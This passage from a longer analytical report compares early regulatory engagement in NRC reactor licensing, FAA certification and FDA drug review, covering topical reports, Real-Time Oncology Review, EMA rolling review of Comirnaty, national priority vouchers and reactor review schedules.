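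Amarin had run the trial it agreed to run, and the trial had met its goal. But the FDA had a good reason to withdraw from the agreement, because it would otherwise have approved a drug based on a measure it no longer trusted. A later trial of 8,179 patients found fewer heart attacks, strokes and related events among those taking Vascepa, and in December 2019, six years after withdrawing, the FDA approved the drug for reducing that risk. ANCHOR could not have shown this benefit, which was what mattered to patients.

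Joby probably lost less than Amarin, at least in wasted testing. The FAA changed its approach while much of Joby's certification testing was still ahead, and many of the old requirements reappeared in the new criteria. The FDA withdrew from its agreement after Amarin had paid for the whole trial. An advance agreement is most valuable to a company just before an expensive test, but the company also has the most to lose if it runs the test and the regulator then withdraws.

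### What is known about time saved

No one seems to have a good measurement of how much time these agreements save. AIA, AEA, GAMA and FAA say that reducing certification time will require early FAA involvement, but they offer this as a principle and not as a measured result. The FAA is similarly cautious in its guide to certification plans, which lists shorter review times and fewer rounds of revision as "potential benefits".

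In Section 310 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, the US Congress ordered an independent study of the future of type certification. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, produced it in November 2025, according to the list in *Certification Publications* from GAMA, the manufacturers' association. GAMA describes the work as a study into a vision for how certification should work. That is different from measuring what early agreements have saved so far, so the study's existence is not evidence of a saving.

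The effect of early agreement would be hard to measure even with good records. The FAA could compare the date of each signed G-1 with the date of the certificate, but simple designs probably reach both sooner. So the FAA would have to compare similar aircraft, and no air taxis have been certified. The agency also has no standard timeline for issuing a G-1, as one manufacturer complained to GAO, so it is hard to tell whether a given G-1 was early or late.

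For drugs, a special protocol assessment is mainly a way to avoid running a second trial because the first had the wrong design, rather than a way to shorten the formal review. It can add about 45 days before a trial starts, which is worthwhile if it prevents that second trial. Nobody can observe this benefit directly, since the badly designed trial never takes place.

The Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, a bill before Congress, would require the FAA to specify when a manufacturer must submit an issue paper and to publish expected time ranges for particular steps in certifying air taxis and similar aircraft. A Senate committee passed an amended version on 22 July 2026, but the House version was still in committee when Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* described the bill's progress.

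## Approving parts of a design before the full application

A reactor developer can ask the NRC to approve part of its safety argument before applying for a permit or licence. This goes further than agreeing a certification basis with the FAA, which settles what an aircraft maker must show without accepting any evidence. The part approved can be as small as a method for calculating fuel temperatures or as large as a complete reactor design. Larger approvals remove more from the later review, and some are very hard for opponents to reopen. But the developer must finish most of a design before it can get the whole design approved.

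### From submission to citation

Suppose a company has written a computer program that predicts how hot its fuel would get in an accident. To get the program approved, the company writes a topical report that explains the underlying physics and compares the program's predictions with experiments. It also prepares a public version of the report without the trade secrets.

NRC staff first check that the report contains enough information to review. If it does, specialists study it, audit the calculations behind it and send the company written questions. The company has to put anything important from the audit into its answers or a revised report.

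The staff then draft a safety evaluation, which explains what they accept and why, and the company checks it for factual errors and trade secrets. The draft may also go to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of technical experts that advises the commissioners. In their 2021 draft paper, the NRC staff wanted the committee involved at this stage so that it would have fewer issues to consider when the application arrived.

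In November 2026, the NRC issued a rule that limits the committee to the reviews the agency thinks the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections. Topical reports aren't licence applications, so the committee may review fewer of them, although a report on unfamiliar technology might still count as novel.

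After the staff finish their evaluation, the company publishes an approved version of the report that includes the evaluation, which later applications cite. This saves the most review work when several reactors use the same report.

### Limitations and conditions

The staff usually approve a method only for certain uses, which they list as "limitations and conditions" in the approved report. They might accept the fuel program for one type of fuel and only up to a certain temperature, because the company has no test data beyond that. They might also require another experiment before the reactor operates.

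When the application arrives, the reviewer checks each of these conditions, such as whether the fuel is the same type and whether the highest temperature in any accident stays below the limit. The extra experiment can probably wait if the company is only asking to start construction. If the temperature goes over the limit, the company has to justify using the program at that temperature, and the staff have to review that justification as new work.

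Both sides can therefore use the conditions to see in advance which design changes would reduce carry-over. The conditions are less helpful for changes that nobody anticipated when the staff wrote them.

### Why methods can come first

In the 2021 draft, NRC staff asked developers of advanced reactors for topical reports on seven subjects:

- the principal design criteria, which are the basic requirements for designing, building and testing equipment that matters for safety
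- the process for choosing which accidents to analyse and classifying equipment by its importance to safety
- fuel qualification, which shows that fuel made to a given specification will perform as the safety case assumes
- the source term, meaning the radioactive material that could escape from the fuel and the reactor
- the quality assurance programme
- a plan for protecting sensitive security information, which the NRC must approve before it shares such information with the developer
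- methods for analysing accidents, including the tests that check the computer programs

Most of these are methods or basic design choices. The staff can approve the fuel-temperature program before the company finishes the design, because approval depends on whether the program gives reliable answers over a range of conditions. To judge whether a particular cooling system is adequate, they need to know its dimensions, materials and site. Even when a developer applies for a construction permit, the design is often too incomplete for the staff to reach final conclusions on some safety and security topics.

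The staff can, for example, review fuel in stages by approving the test plan, watching some of the tests, and later checking the results. They can approve the plan years before they check the results, but the fuel may still fail the tests. If the developer wants to use old test data instead, it has to show that the old fuel was similar enough to the new fuel and that the original researchers worked to adequate quality standards.

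### Kairos Power's Hermes reactor

Hermes is a 35-megawatt test reactor designed by the US company Kairos Power for a site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Its uranium fuel comes in particles the size of poppy seeds, each with several protective coatings, inside pebbles the size of golf balls. The pebbles float in a molten fluoride salt called Flibe, which cools the reactor at close to atmospheric pressure. Kairos relies on the particles and the salt to hold in radioactive material, so Hermes has no pressure-tight containment building. The NRC had little experience licensing reactors of this kind.

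Kairos began working with the NRC in 2018 and applied for a construction permit on 29 September 2021. *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (Dorman, 2023), a paper from the NRC's executive director for operations, lists eleven topical reports, eight of which the application cited. The dates below come from the NRC's document numbers, which encode the date each document entered the agency's system.

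| Subject of the report | Date in document number | Cited for Hermes? |
|---|---|---|
| Principal design criteria | June 2020 | Yes |
| Reactor coolant | August 2020 | Yes |
| Choosing accidents and classifying equipment by risk | November 2020 | No |
| Scaling of experiments | January 2021 | No |
| Quality assurance | December 2021 | No |
| Fuel performance | May 2022 | Yes |
| Source term | May 2022 | Yes |
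| Which regulations apply | June 2022 | Yes |
| Fuel qualification | March 2023 | Yes |
| Metals | April 2023 | Yes |
| Graphite | April 2023 | Yes |

Judging by these dates, only two of the eight cited reports were in their approved form when Kairos applied. An approved version can appear after the staff finish their evaluation, so this count may slightly understate the NRC's progress. But the staff dated their evaluation of the report on regulations 26 May 2022, eight months after the application, and by then Kairos was on Revision 4. The last two approved versions appeared about two months before the staff completed the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Related to the Kairos Power LLC Construction Permit Application* (2023) in June 2023.

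The 2021 draft advised developers to submit topical reports early enough for the staff to finish reviewing them before the application arrived. For Hermes, much of this work apparently took place during the formal review instead, which complicates using Hermes to measure the benefit of starting early.

The review of the source-term report is the clearest example of work that the staff did not have to repeat. Kairos wanted credit for the salt as a barrier, so the staff had to know how much radioactive material the salt would retain if some fuel particles failed. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* authorising the permit, they examined this when they reviewed the topical report. In the later review, they could concentrate on how Kairos had applied the method to Hermes.

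That still meant checking the maximum hypothetical accident, a deliberately severe case that should produce a larger radiation dose than any credible accident. Kairos had to justify the temperatures it assumed and calculate the dose at the site boundary, which was well below the limit. The fuel and salt held fission products such as caesium and iodine so well that most of the calculated dose came from argon and tritium.

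Some of the other reports settled less. An existing standard covered steel at high temperatures, but not the effect of Flibe on the metal. The staff approved Kairos's plan for testing this, but Kairos still had to produce the results. The graphite report likewise gave a method for determining how graphite would behave.

The staff confirmed that Kairos had met the conditions on the eight reports or could reasonably leave them until it applied for an operating licence. Kairos still had to answer several hundred questions about the rest of the design in audit meetings and correspondence, although the staff sent only three formal requests for additional information. Nobody knows how many more questions the staff would have asked without the topical reports.

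The construction permit itself did not approve the safety of the design. A developer can request approval of particular features at that stage, but Kairos did not. It has to submit the final design with its application for an operating licence. The staff will then also review the hazard from beryllium in the salt and how Kairos controls tritium.

### Approving a site or a whole design

A topical report is an agreement with the NRC's staff, so it does not bind the commissioners or the judges at a licensing hearing. An opponent with a right to take part in the hearing can still argue that the report's method is wrong. Nobody tried this with Hermes, because nobody petitioned to intervene.

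The NRC also grants larger approvals that offer more protection. It created early site permits and design certifications in 1989 to resolve safety and environmental issues early, according to a later NRC rulemaking notice. Its staff can also issue a standard design approval.

| Approval | Who grants it | What it settles | What opponents can still contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical report | NRC staff | One subject, within stated conditions | The method and its use, at a licensing hearing |
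| Early site permit | The NRC, after a hearing | Whether a site suits a reactor within stated limits | Whether the chosen reactor fits those limits, and significant new environmental information |
| Standard design approval | NRC staff | All or a major part of a design, for later reviews by the staff and advisory committee | The design, at a licensing hearing |
| Design certification | The Commission, as a regulation | A nearly complete design that many sites can use | Usually only site-specific matters and departures from the design |

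Suppose an opponent thinks a reactor's passive cooling system is unreliable. If the developer has a standard design approval, NRC staff must rely on their earlier conclusion unless significant new information comes up, but the opponent can still argue the point before the hearing judges. If the NRC has certified the design, the opponent's main chance to object came when the agency was writing the regulation certifying it. After that, the opponent generally has to get the regulation waived or changed, which is much harder.

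Certification also prevents the NRC from demanding a design change simply because its engineers now prefer another solution. The agency needs a stronger reason, such as ensuring adequate protection of the public. When a company applies to build a certified design, the safety review can focus on the site and on any departures from the design. The staff still have to review the environmental effects.

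A contested application for a combined licence can also use a faster hearing track if it cites a certified design, under new rules for hearings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026. Disputes over new reactors usually go on the standard track, which generally matches an 18-month review, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

Other details may soon change, because in July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting much of its licensing framework, including the rules for site permits and certified designs. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the chairman wanted the commissioners to receive a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

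### Reusing another department's evidence

The Departments of Energy and Defense can authorise some reactors without an NRC licence. A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 lets developers of commercial reactors use test data and analyses from those projects in their NRC applications.

The NRC's existing rules gave developers two ways to show that the safety features of a new kind of reactor would work. The new rule adds a third, which is to cite an earlier authorisation from either department together with successful tests of the design. Under the version the NRC (2026) proposed in April, the applicant must show how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC requirements and account for any changes in the design, hazards, site or safety assumptions. For example, an applicant planning a plant beside a river might be able to reuse a fuel test from a remote laboratory, but not the laboratory's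 flood analysis.

Oklo may eventually be able to use this route for Aurora, but the Energy Department's approval of its preliminary safety analysis would not be enough, because testing must also show that the design works safely. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* points to another group of likely users, the five companies that won Army contracts in August to build microreactors at military bases.

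The NRC has also issued voluntary guidance for these applicants, which took effect on 23 November (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI*, 2026). The draft, described in detail by National Law Review (2026), covered ten areas, including four from the staff's list of topical reports (design criteria, accident selection, source term and quality assurance). It advised developers to contact the NRC during the other department's review of the reactor, but they would still have to file a complete application. A developer that waits until the reactor has run may find that its tests didn't measure something the NRC needs.

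Critics fear that the NRC will accept other agencies' conclusions without checking them properly. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* lists the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Oregon Department of Energy among them. Critics pointed out that some of the evidence might be classified, which would make civilian oversight harder. They also worried that the departments accept different levels of risk and have different containment practices.

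The NRC replied that applicants must meet the same requirements as before, and it added a subsection to the final rule to make this clear. It also denied that it was delegating its decisions, saying that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review".

This is a good answer to the charge that the NRC has given away its legal authority, but a weaker answer to the worry about how thorough its staff's reviews will be. Executive Order 14300, which led to the rule, directs the agency to concentrate on new risks and not to revisit those the other departments have already addressed. The NRC expects to avoid duplicating technical reviews. If its staff accept an Energy Department calculation without redoing it, the public depends on the quality of the department's review, and the department also runs the reactor's programme.

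Staff shortages add to the worry. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC was losing its most experienced people, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. An overstretched reviewer has a strong reason to accept someone else's work. Some supporters of the rule share part of this concern. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance backed reuse in its *NIA Public Comments* (2026) but wanted the NRC to make its independence visible.

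It would help if the NRC published, for each application, which findings its staff accepted from another department and which they checked themselves. The agency expects the rule to save money, but in April it could not usefully estimate how much, because the savings depend on how many developers use the route and how closely their commercial plants match the tested reactors.

### The limits of approval in parts

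Separate approvals can miss problems that arise when the parts work together. In Hermes, the amount of radioactive material that escapes the fuel depends partly on the fuel's temperature. That temperature depends on how the salt flows through channels in graphite blocks, which change shape under radiation. A change to the graphite may therefore push the fuel outside the conditions of a different topical report.

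This is why the NRC staff judged Hermes's containment features both individually and in combination. However many topical reports the staff have approved, someone still has to assess the assembled design. The proposed reuse rule reflected the same difficulty. Under one of the licensing frameworks it covers, applicants would have to consider effects across the whole plant.

Some approvals also go unused. For its Hermes test reactor, Kairos did not need the report on choosing accidents by risk, because it based its analysis on the maximum hypothetical accident, an accepted approach for test reactors. Kairos may still use the report for a later power reactor. The NRC certified the System 80+ design in 1997, but no company ever applied to build one in the United States. A regulator that offers early approval will spend some of its time on products that are never built.

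Topical reports can also create a queue, because the specialists who review them are often the people the NRC needs to review formal applications. A developer that waits for every approval may have to file late. If it files without waiting, as Kairos did, the application reviewers have to work with findings that the staff may still revise. With fewer experienced staff, the NRC should probably start with the reports that several future applications are likely to cite.

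## Submitting and reviewing drug evidence in instalments

A drug company can sometimes send the FDA finished parts of an application before the rest is ready. Reviewers may then have read much of the evidence by the time the last part arrives, but the FDA still makes one decision on the whole application. The company generally can't get one part approved in advance, the way a reactor developer can with a topical report.

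### Sending early, reading early and deciding sooner

People often use "rolling review" for three different practices. Suppose a company is preparing an application for a new cancer pill. It finishes the manufacturing file in January, the animal studies in March and the clinical file at the end of May. In a rolling submission, the company sends each file as soon as it is ready. In a real-time review, FDA staff start reading before the application is complete. With a shorter target, such as priority review's eight months instead of twelve, the FDA aims to decide sooner, even if no one read the files early. A drug can benefit from any of these practices without the others.

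The FDA accepts rolling submissions for drugs with fast track or breakthrough status, two designations for promising treatments of serious diseases. Gao, Roberts and Guy explain in *Maximizing Regulatory Review Efficiency* (2022) that the company has to send complete modules, the large sections that make up every application. Federal law allows the FDA to start reviewing these early modules but does not require it to, and the official time limits don't apply until the application is complete. The FDA may therefore leave an early module unread for months.

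The FDA has good reasons to wait. Its reviewers have other applications with deadlines, and the company may never finish this one. A doctor on the review team also can't learn much about the pill's benefits from a manufacturing file.

### Real-Time Oncology Review, step by step

After a trial ends, a company usually needs at least several months to assemble its application. In February 2018, the FDA's cancer centre began a pilot called Real-Time Oncology Review (RTOR) so that its reviewers could start their review during that time. The company sends parts of the application's modules, such as the main trial's datasets, before it has written the full study report.

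The company applies once it has locked the trial database (so patient records can no longer change) and has the top-line results (the main findings on benefit and harm). Under FDA's *Real-Time Oncology Review (RTOR)* (2023), the drug should look substantially better than existing treatments, and the trial should measure something easy to interpret, such as survival. The application also shouldn't contain anything likely to need a longer review, such as a question for outside advisers or a new programme for managing a serious side effect.

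If the FDA accepts the request, it and the company agree on dates for up to three early packages and a final one. The early packages include the top-line tables, the trial protocol, the plan for analysing the data, the datasets, the company's statistical programs and a proposed label. FDA staff run their own analyses, so they can't begin the detailed review until they have the key datasets.

The FDA also prefers the company to complete an assessment aid, a document that follows the FDA's own review template and summarises the evidence on benefits and risks. According to Gao and colleagues, it may run to 100 pages for a new drug and 75 for a new use of an existing one. FDA staff check everything in it against the study reports, so padding slows the review. The aid saves reviewers some writing, but it also lets the company frame the questions. This is a milder form of the closeness that critics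 saw in the FDA's work with the maker of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

FDA's *Real-Time Oncology Review* gives a rough timetable, counted from the top-line results:

| Weeks | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | The company asks to join, and the FDA decides within about 20 business days |
| 3 to 6 | They agree when each package will arrive |
| 6 to 9 | The company starts sending data |
| 10 to 16 | They meet, and the FDA may raise problems or ask for more analyses |
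| 16 to 22 | The company completes the application, and the review clock starts |

On this timetable, reviewers have some of the data for 7 to 16 weeks before the review clock starts. In *Off The Clock?*, the trade publication Pink Sheet made the same point about a two-week review.

The FDA keeps its usual target date for the decision and does not promise to act sooner. It can remove an application from the programme and tell the company to file in the ordinary way.

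### Measured times, and whether the FDA chose easy cases

The largest reported reduction in review time is for new uses of drugs already on the market. *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals* (Dhodapkar, Ross and Ramachandran, 2023) examined 146 such approvals from 2017 to 2019. The 12 that went through RTOR took a median of 3 months, compared with 6 months for other approvals with priority review. The comparison group is a little unclear, because the results table gives 49 approvals while the text implies 38 for cancer drugs alone.

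Three months is about as long as the head start in the FDA's timetable, so much of the work may simply have been done before the clock started. Patients still gain if the company needed that time to assemble the application anyway, but they gain less if preparing the early packages delays the final one. To measure the gain, researchers would have to compare the time from database lock to approval, but these studies measure only from submission of the complete application.

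For new drugs, it is hard to see any saving at all. Gao and colleagues, who worked for the drug company Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, compared the new cancer drugs approved in 2020:

| Group | Drugs | Mean months from complete application to approval |
|---|---|---|
| RTOR | 5 | 6.0 |
| All others | 11 | 6.5 |
| Others with priority review | 9 | 6.0 |
| Others with breakthrough status | 5 | 5.9 |

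All five RTOR drugs also had priority review and breakthrough status, and they were no faster than other drugs that had both. Five drugs are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but Genentech had taken part in the programme six times and had no obvious reason to understate it.

Other studies compare approvals with the FDA's target date, which makes the programme look better. *Analysis of the Real-Time Oncology Review (RTOR) Pilot Program* (Feng, Virparia and Mui, 2021) examined the first four new drugs to go through it, three of which the FDA approved 2.8 to 4.1 months early. But the nine drugs in the paper's table that had priority review without RTOR also beat their eight-month target, by about two months on average. Pink Sheet's *Real-Time Oncology Review Speeds Supplements At US FDA*, an analysis of 72 approvals, put the benefit at two weeks for new drugs with priority review and 1.8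 months for other priority applications.

The FDA openly selected easy cases through its entry rules. At first it excluded new drugs, changes of formulation and drugs that needed a companion diagnostic test, according to Pink Sheet's *Real-Time Oncology Review Has Sponsors Rethinking What Data To Share*. It later relaxed these limits but still prefers simple trials with clear results, which reviewers would probably assess quickly under any procedure.

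The fourth new drug that Feng and colleagues studied, Blenrep, was a harder case. It treats the blood cancer multiple myeloma but could damage patients' eyes, so the FDA took it to an advisory committee in July 2020. The agency approved it on the target date, with no time saved.

The published averages also leave out any applications that entered the programme and were then rejected. Mooghali, Mohammad and colleagues (2024) found that 76 of 363 cancer approvals from 2018 to 2023 had used RTOR (*Premarket Evidence and Postmarketing Requirements for Real-Time Oncology Review Indication Approvals*), but the FDA does not publish the total number of submissions.

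Mooghali and colleagues also worried about the quality of the evidence. In 48 of the 76 approvals, the main trials relied only on surrogate measures, such as tumour shrinkage, which may not predict whether patients live longer or feel better. This is a fair concern about cancer drugs, but the study did not compare these approvals with the other 287, so it can't show that early review caused the reliance on surrogate measures.

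A fair test would compare RTOR drugs with equally simple applications outside the programme. Until someone does that, three months is probably the upper end of what RTOR saves on new uses of known drugs, and the saving for new drugs may be close to zero.

### The European review of a COVID-19 vaccine

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, used rolling review for vaccines during the pandemic. It committed its assessors to reading each package as it arrived, a commitment the FDA does not make for rolling submissions. The assessors then sent the company questions while the trials continued.

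Comirnaty, BioNTech and Pfizer's vaccine, was one of the first to go through this process. EMA's *Rapporteur Rolling Review critical assessment report* (2020), written by the lead assessor (rapporteur) from Sweden's medicines agency, gives the dates of the early rounds.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October | The first round begins, with data from laboratory studies |
| 7 November | The second round begins |
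| 19 November | The lead assessor reports on manufacturing quality |
| 23 November | Comments on that report are due |
| 30 November | BioNTech files the formal application, with results from the large clinical trial |
| 21 December | The EMA's committee recommends authorisation |

The formal review took three weeks, but the EMA had been working on the vaccine for eleven weeks. Both periods are very short for the EMA. *20 Years of FDA Leadership in Novel Cancer Drug Approvals* (Friends of Cancer Research, 2025) reports that the EMA's median review time for 152 new cancer drugs was 422 days, against 207 at the FDA.

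Rolling review was only one reason for that difference. Governments also wanted the vaccine urgently, the trial gave a clear result, and the EMA prioritised the work. European rules normally reserve at least 80 days for the scientific assessment, but the lead assessor can declare that it took less. For this vaccine, he signed that declaration on 19 November, 44 days after the first round began.

The EMA later used the same approach for a version of Comirnaty adapted to new variants. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the agency started with the manufacturing data and planned to add clinical results when they became available.

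### The staff it takes and the work it displaces

A copy of the Comirnaty review papers in the Danish Parliament's files gives some idea of how much work the review took. In it, EMA (2020) listed at least 17 assessors from the French agency, which supplied the second lead assessor. Seven worked on manufacturing quality, four on clinical evidence, three on viral safety and three on laboratory and animal studies. Sweden had its own team, and other countries could comment. EMA's final *Assessment report* (2020) was 140 pages long. These documents don't show how many hours people worked or which other medicines waited, so we can't tell from them how much one fast review delayed the others.

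Companies bear some of the burden too. Genentech found RTOR most demanding in the first 12 weeks after it learned a trial's results, when its statisticians had to prepare datasets quickly. It also had less time to answer the FDA's questions, which could come at any point after the first package. A small company might struggle with this even if its drug were as good as a larger company's.

Reviewing one company's evidence early could delay the FDA's advice to others. For fiscal 2024, the agency counted 3,691 actions towards its goals for deciding applications and 12,770 towards its goals for meetings, replies and notices. It met all ten of the decision goals but only 25 of the other 32. This suggests that when staff are short of time, they protect decision dates and let meetings and replies slip.

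Faster review may also reduce safety. Dhodapkar and colleagues cited earlier research linking shorter reviews of new drugs to more FDA safety actions after approval. This link is a reason to add staff when deadlines get shorter, although it does not prove that haste caused the problems.

### The national priority voucher

In June 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced a programme that combined all three practices. A company with a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher could send parts of its application early, get early attention from reviewers, and expect a faster decision. The FDA promised to cut reviews from about 10 to 12 months to one or two, counted from the final submission. The company had to send the manufacturing section and a draft label at least 60 days before the final submission, and answer questions promptly. The FDA could take longer if the evidence was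 incomplete, ambiguous or unusually complex.

The promise soon became harder to interpret. When the first nine vouchers went out in October 2025, FDA counted the one or two months from filing. By February 2026, it described about 60 days of work before submission, 14 to 21 days to decide whether to file the application, and 30 to 60 days of review, or roughly three and a half to four and a half months in total.

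This would still be fast, but the right comparison for many of these drugs is the eight-month priority review, since an important new treatment would often qualify for it anyway.

The first approval came on 9 December 2025, for the antibiotic Augmentin XR. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* says the FDA chose the drug to strengthen US manufacturing, not because it was new or met an unmet need. According to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*, the first four approvals came within two months, but the FDA rejected an application from Disc Medicine, another voucher holder.

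Those early successes were probably not the hardest cases. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* describes the fifth approval, on 1 April 2026, as the first for a drug with a new active ingredient. One of the first four approvals was for a higher dose of semaglutide, the active ingredient in several well-known diabetes and weight-loss drugs.

Some decisions took longer. By 5 January 2026, the FDA had accepted an application to give Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield to younger children and set a target date of 29 April, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA's expedited drug review activity*. Although Tzield had a voucher, that date was almost four months away, and the FDA did not approve the new use until June.

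Critics objected to both the speed and the choice of drugs. Public Citizen's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026) called the timelines "unnecessarily and dangerously short" and argued that Congress had never authorised the scheme. Another consumer group, CSPI (2026), complained that the FDA was selecting products for political reasons outside its remit. *This Week at FDA* (Eglovitch, 2026) noted that by March there were also doubts about Makary's claims of how fast the reviews had been.

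The complaint about selection seems the stronger one. The FDA could give a voucher to a company that agreed to lower its prices or move manufacturing to the United States, and neither makes the evidence easier to review. RTOR's entry rules favour simple applications. That makes its results hard to interpret, but it also means that fast reviews go to applications that suit them. With the voucher, staff could have to review a complex application to a deadline that someone else had chosen for other reasons.

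Makary left in May 2026, and the programme then stalled. BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* cited a Reuters report in November, based on six anonymous sources, that the FDA had shelved the programme. By then 22 drugs had received vouchers and 12 had won approval, five of them after Makary left. The FDA had awarded no new vouchers since he left, and the council of political appointees that discussed voucher drugs had stopped working. The FDA replied that work under the pilot was continuing and that its staff were still evaluating applications with vouchers.

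It's unclear what this means for companies that already hold one, such as Compass Pathways, which had recently applied for approval of a psychedelic treatment for depression. A company that has reorganised its work to send files early can lose the promised benefit if the agency's leadership changes, because the benefit was promised under a pilot rather than by law.

### What makes instalments workable

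RTOR suits products that no longer change. By the time the company sends its first package, the trial has ended, the database is locked, and the drug that patients took is normally the one the company wants to sell. Carry-over, as the earlier model uses the term, should be high because most of what reviewers learn in week 8 will still hold in week 20. If the company changed the formulation between those weeks, reviewers would have to check whether the trial results still applied.

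Before it sees the results, the company also has to say how it will analyse the data. Otherwise, it could try several analyses and submit the most favourable one as its top-line result, and reviewers might spend weeks on a finding that later turned out to be unreliable. RTOR reviewers get the protocol, its amendments and the statistical plan along with the early data, so they can check whether the company followed its plan.

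Finally, different people must be able to review the files separately. A chemist can judge whether a factory makes consistent tablets without knowing how long patients survived. Novartis's first package for its breast cancer drug Piqray contained manufacturing information, and the animal studies and some clinical datasets followed soon after. The label is harder to review separately because it has to reflect every discipline's findings.

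Dividing an application into batches adds work because someone has to track which version of each file the reviewers have seen. Deciphera sent its application for the stomach and bowel cancer drug Qinlock in six batches in less than two months, but the FDA now recommends no more than four batches.

The FDA also tried a simpler way to split applications for new uses of drugs outside cancer. In that pilot, called STAR, the company sent nearly everything first, then the final study reports and summaries about two months later. In November 2025, FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025) recorded the agency's proposal to phase STAR out and use its lessons elsewhere. The minutes give no reason, so the proposal isn't evidence that splitting failed.

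### When later data contradict earlier data

New evidence can still arrive after the company locks the database. Patients often keep taking the drug after the cut-off date, and the company has to report any further side effects in a safety update. In RTOR, the FDA may want this update earlier than the usual 90 days after a priority application is submitted.

Suppose the first package for the new cancer pill shows that it delays tumour growth by four months, and the safety update then reveals several cases of liver failure. The manufacturing review and the finding on tumour growth still stand, but the reviewers have to reconsider the dose, the label and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They may also need outside advisers, and that need would probably have kept the drug out of the programme if anyone had known about the liver problem at the start.

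If this happens before the application is complete, the company can analyse the cases and send the results with the final package. The resulting delay won't appear in official statistics. If it happens later, the FDA can reject the application or, for a major addition to a new drug application, extend its target date by up to three months.

Reviewers also need to know which of their earlier conclusions to reopen. The FDA told Novartis to send a marked-up version of each updated Piqray document and a summary of the changes. This helps with changes that the company notices, but a reviewer who has spent two months on promising results may still be attached to that first impression and slower to take a late warning seriously, though none of the RTOR studies tested for this.

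Sometimes contradictory evidence arrives only after approval. The FDA approved Blenrep in August 2020 because about a third of patients in a trial without a comparison group had responded to it, and it required a randomised trial to confirm the benefit. That trial failed to show that Blenrep held off the disease longer than an existing treatment, and GlaxoSmithKline began withdrawing the drug from the US market in November 2022. The FDA approved it again in October 2025, in combination with other drugs. Reviewing the first trial's data early could not have prevented the reversal, because the randomised trial had not yet produced results.

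## Whether early engagement shortened reactor reviews

The NRC has finished only a handful of new reactor reviews in recent years, too few for the kind of comparison researchers can make across dozens of cancer drug approvals. But in 2021 its staff made developers a specific offer about review times, and the agency has since published planned and actual times for several projects. The reviews got faster, but it is hard to tell whether early engagement was the reason, because the NRC changed several other things at about the same time.

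### The six-month offer

In 2021 the NRC staff offered a schedule at least six months shorter than the generic one to developers that completed the full set of early activities and met three other conditions. The developer had to keep the design largely the same between the early work and the application, make no substantive changes after filing, and answer the staff's questions by the agreed dates. A developer that completed only some of the activities might get a smaller reduction, which the staff would decide case by case.

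The current version is an appendix to guidance that the NRC issued in March 2024. It keeps the six months and the three conditions, but the wording is softer. In 2021 the staff said they "will establish" the shorter schedule, while the 2024 text says that completing the activities "would allow" them to do so. In a later notice, the NRC asked developers for their plans through fiscal 2028 and still referred them to this appendix. However, the agency was revising its advice on early engagement in December 2025.

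The best test of the offer is Kemmerer 1, a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower is building in Wyoming. When the staff accepted the application in May 2024, they planned a 27-month review, according to *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan 2025), a report for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. The generic schedule was then 36 months, and Executive Order 14300 did not change the deadlines until a year later. The shorter schedule is consistent with the offer, but the staff could always set one for other reasons and might not have needed 36 months anyway.

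Long Mott, a plant of four gas-cooled reactors that X-energy designed for a Dow chemical site in Texas, is a less encouraging case. The companies had worked with the NRC since 2018, according to the Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*. By the time the staff set the review schedule in June 2025, the NRC had cut its generic schedule to 18 months, and Long Mott's was no shorter. The Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River project got 17 months, and the NRC's July 2026 slides, *Advanced Reactor Landscape Commission Meeting*, listed 16 months for a small reactor at the University of Illinois.

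If the NRC still took six months off the generic schedule, a developer that had completed the programme would get a 12-month schedule. It seems more likely that all developers now get the shorter schedule, whether or not they did the early work, than that these developers didn't complete every activity on the list.

### Planned and actual times

The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* gives the planned and actual times for the first five reviews below, and the savings against the staff's resource estimates. The NRC's table has no columns for early contact or topical reports, so those entries come from other sources. A dash means these sources give no figure.

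| Project | Planned months | Actual months | Resources below estimate | Contact before filing | Approved topical reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 21 | 18 | 6% | About 3 years | 8 cited, apparently 2 approved by filing |
| Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 | 43% | – | – |
| Abilene Christian University | 22 | 21 | 13% | – | – |
| NuScale US460 | 24 | 22 | 8% | – | – |
| Kemmerer 1 | 27 | 18 | 11% | "Years" | 15 |
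| Long Mott | 18 | About 17 | – | About 7 years | – |
| Clinch River | 17 | – | – | About 3 years | – |

NuScale sought a standard design approval, and the other projects all sought construction permits. Hermes 2 is a pair of test reactors that Kairos Power designed after the original Hermes. The Abilene Christian reactor is a small research reactor cooled by molten salt.

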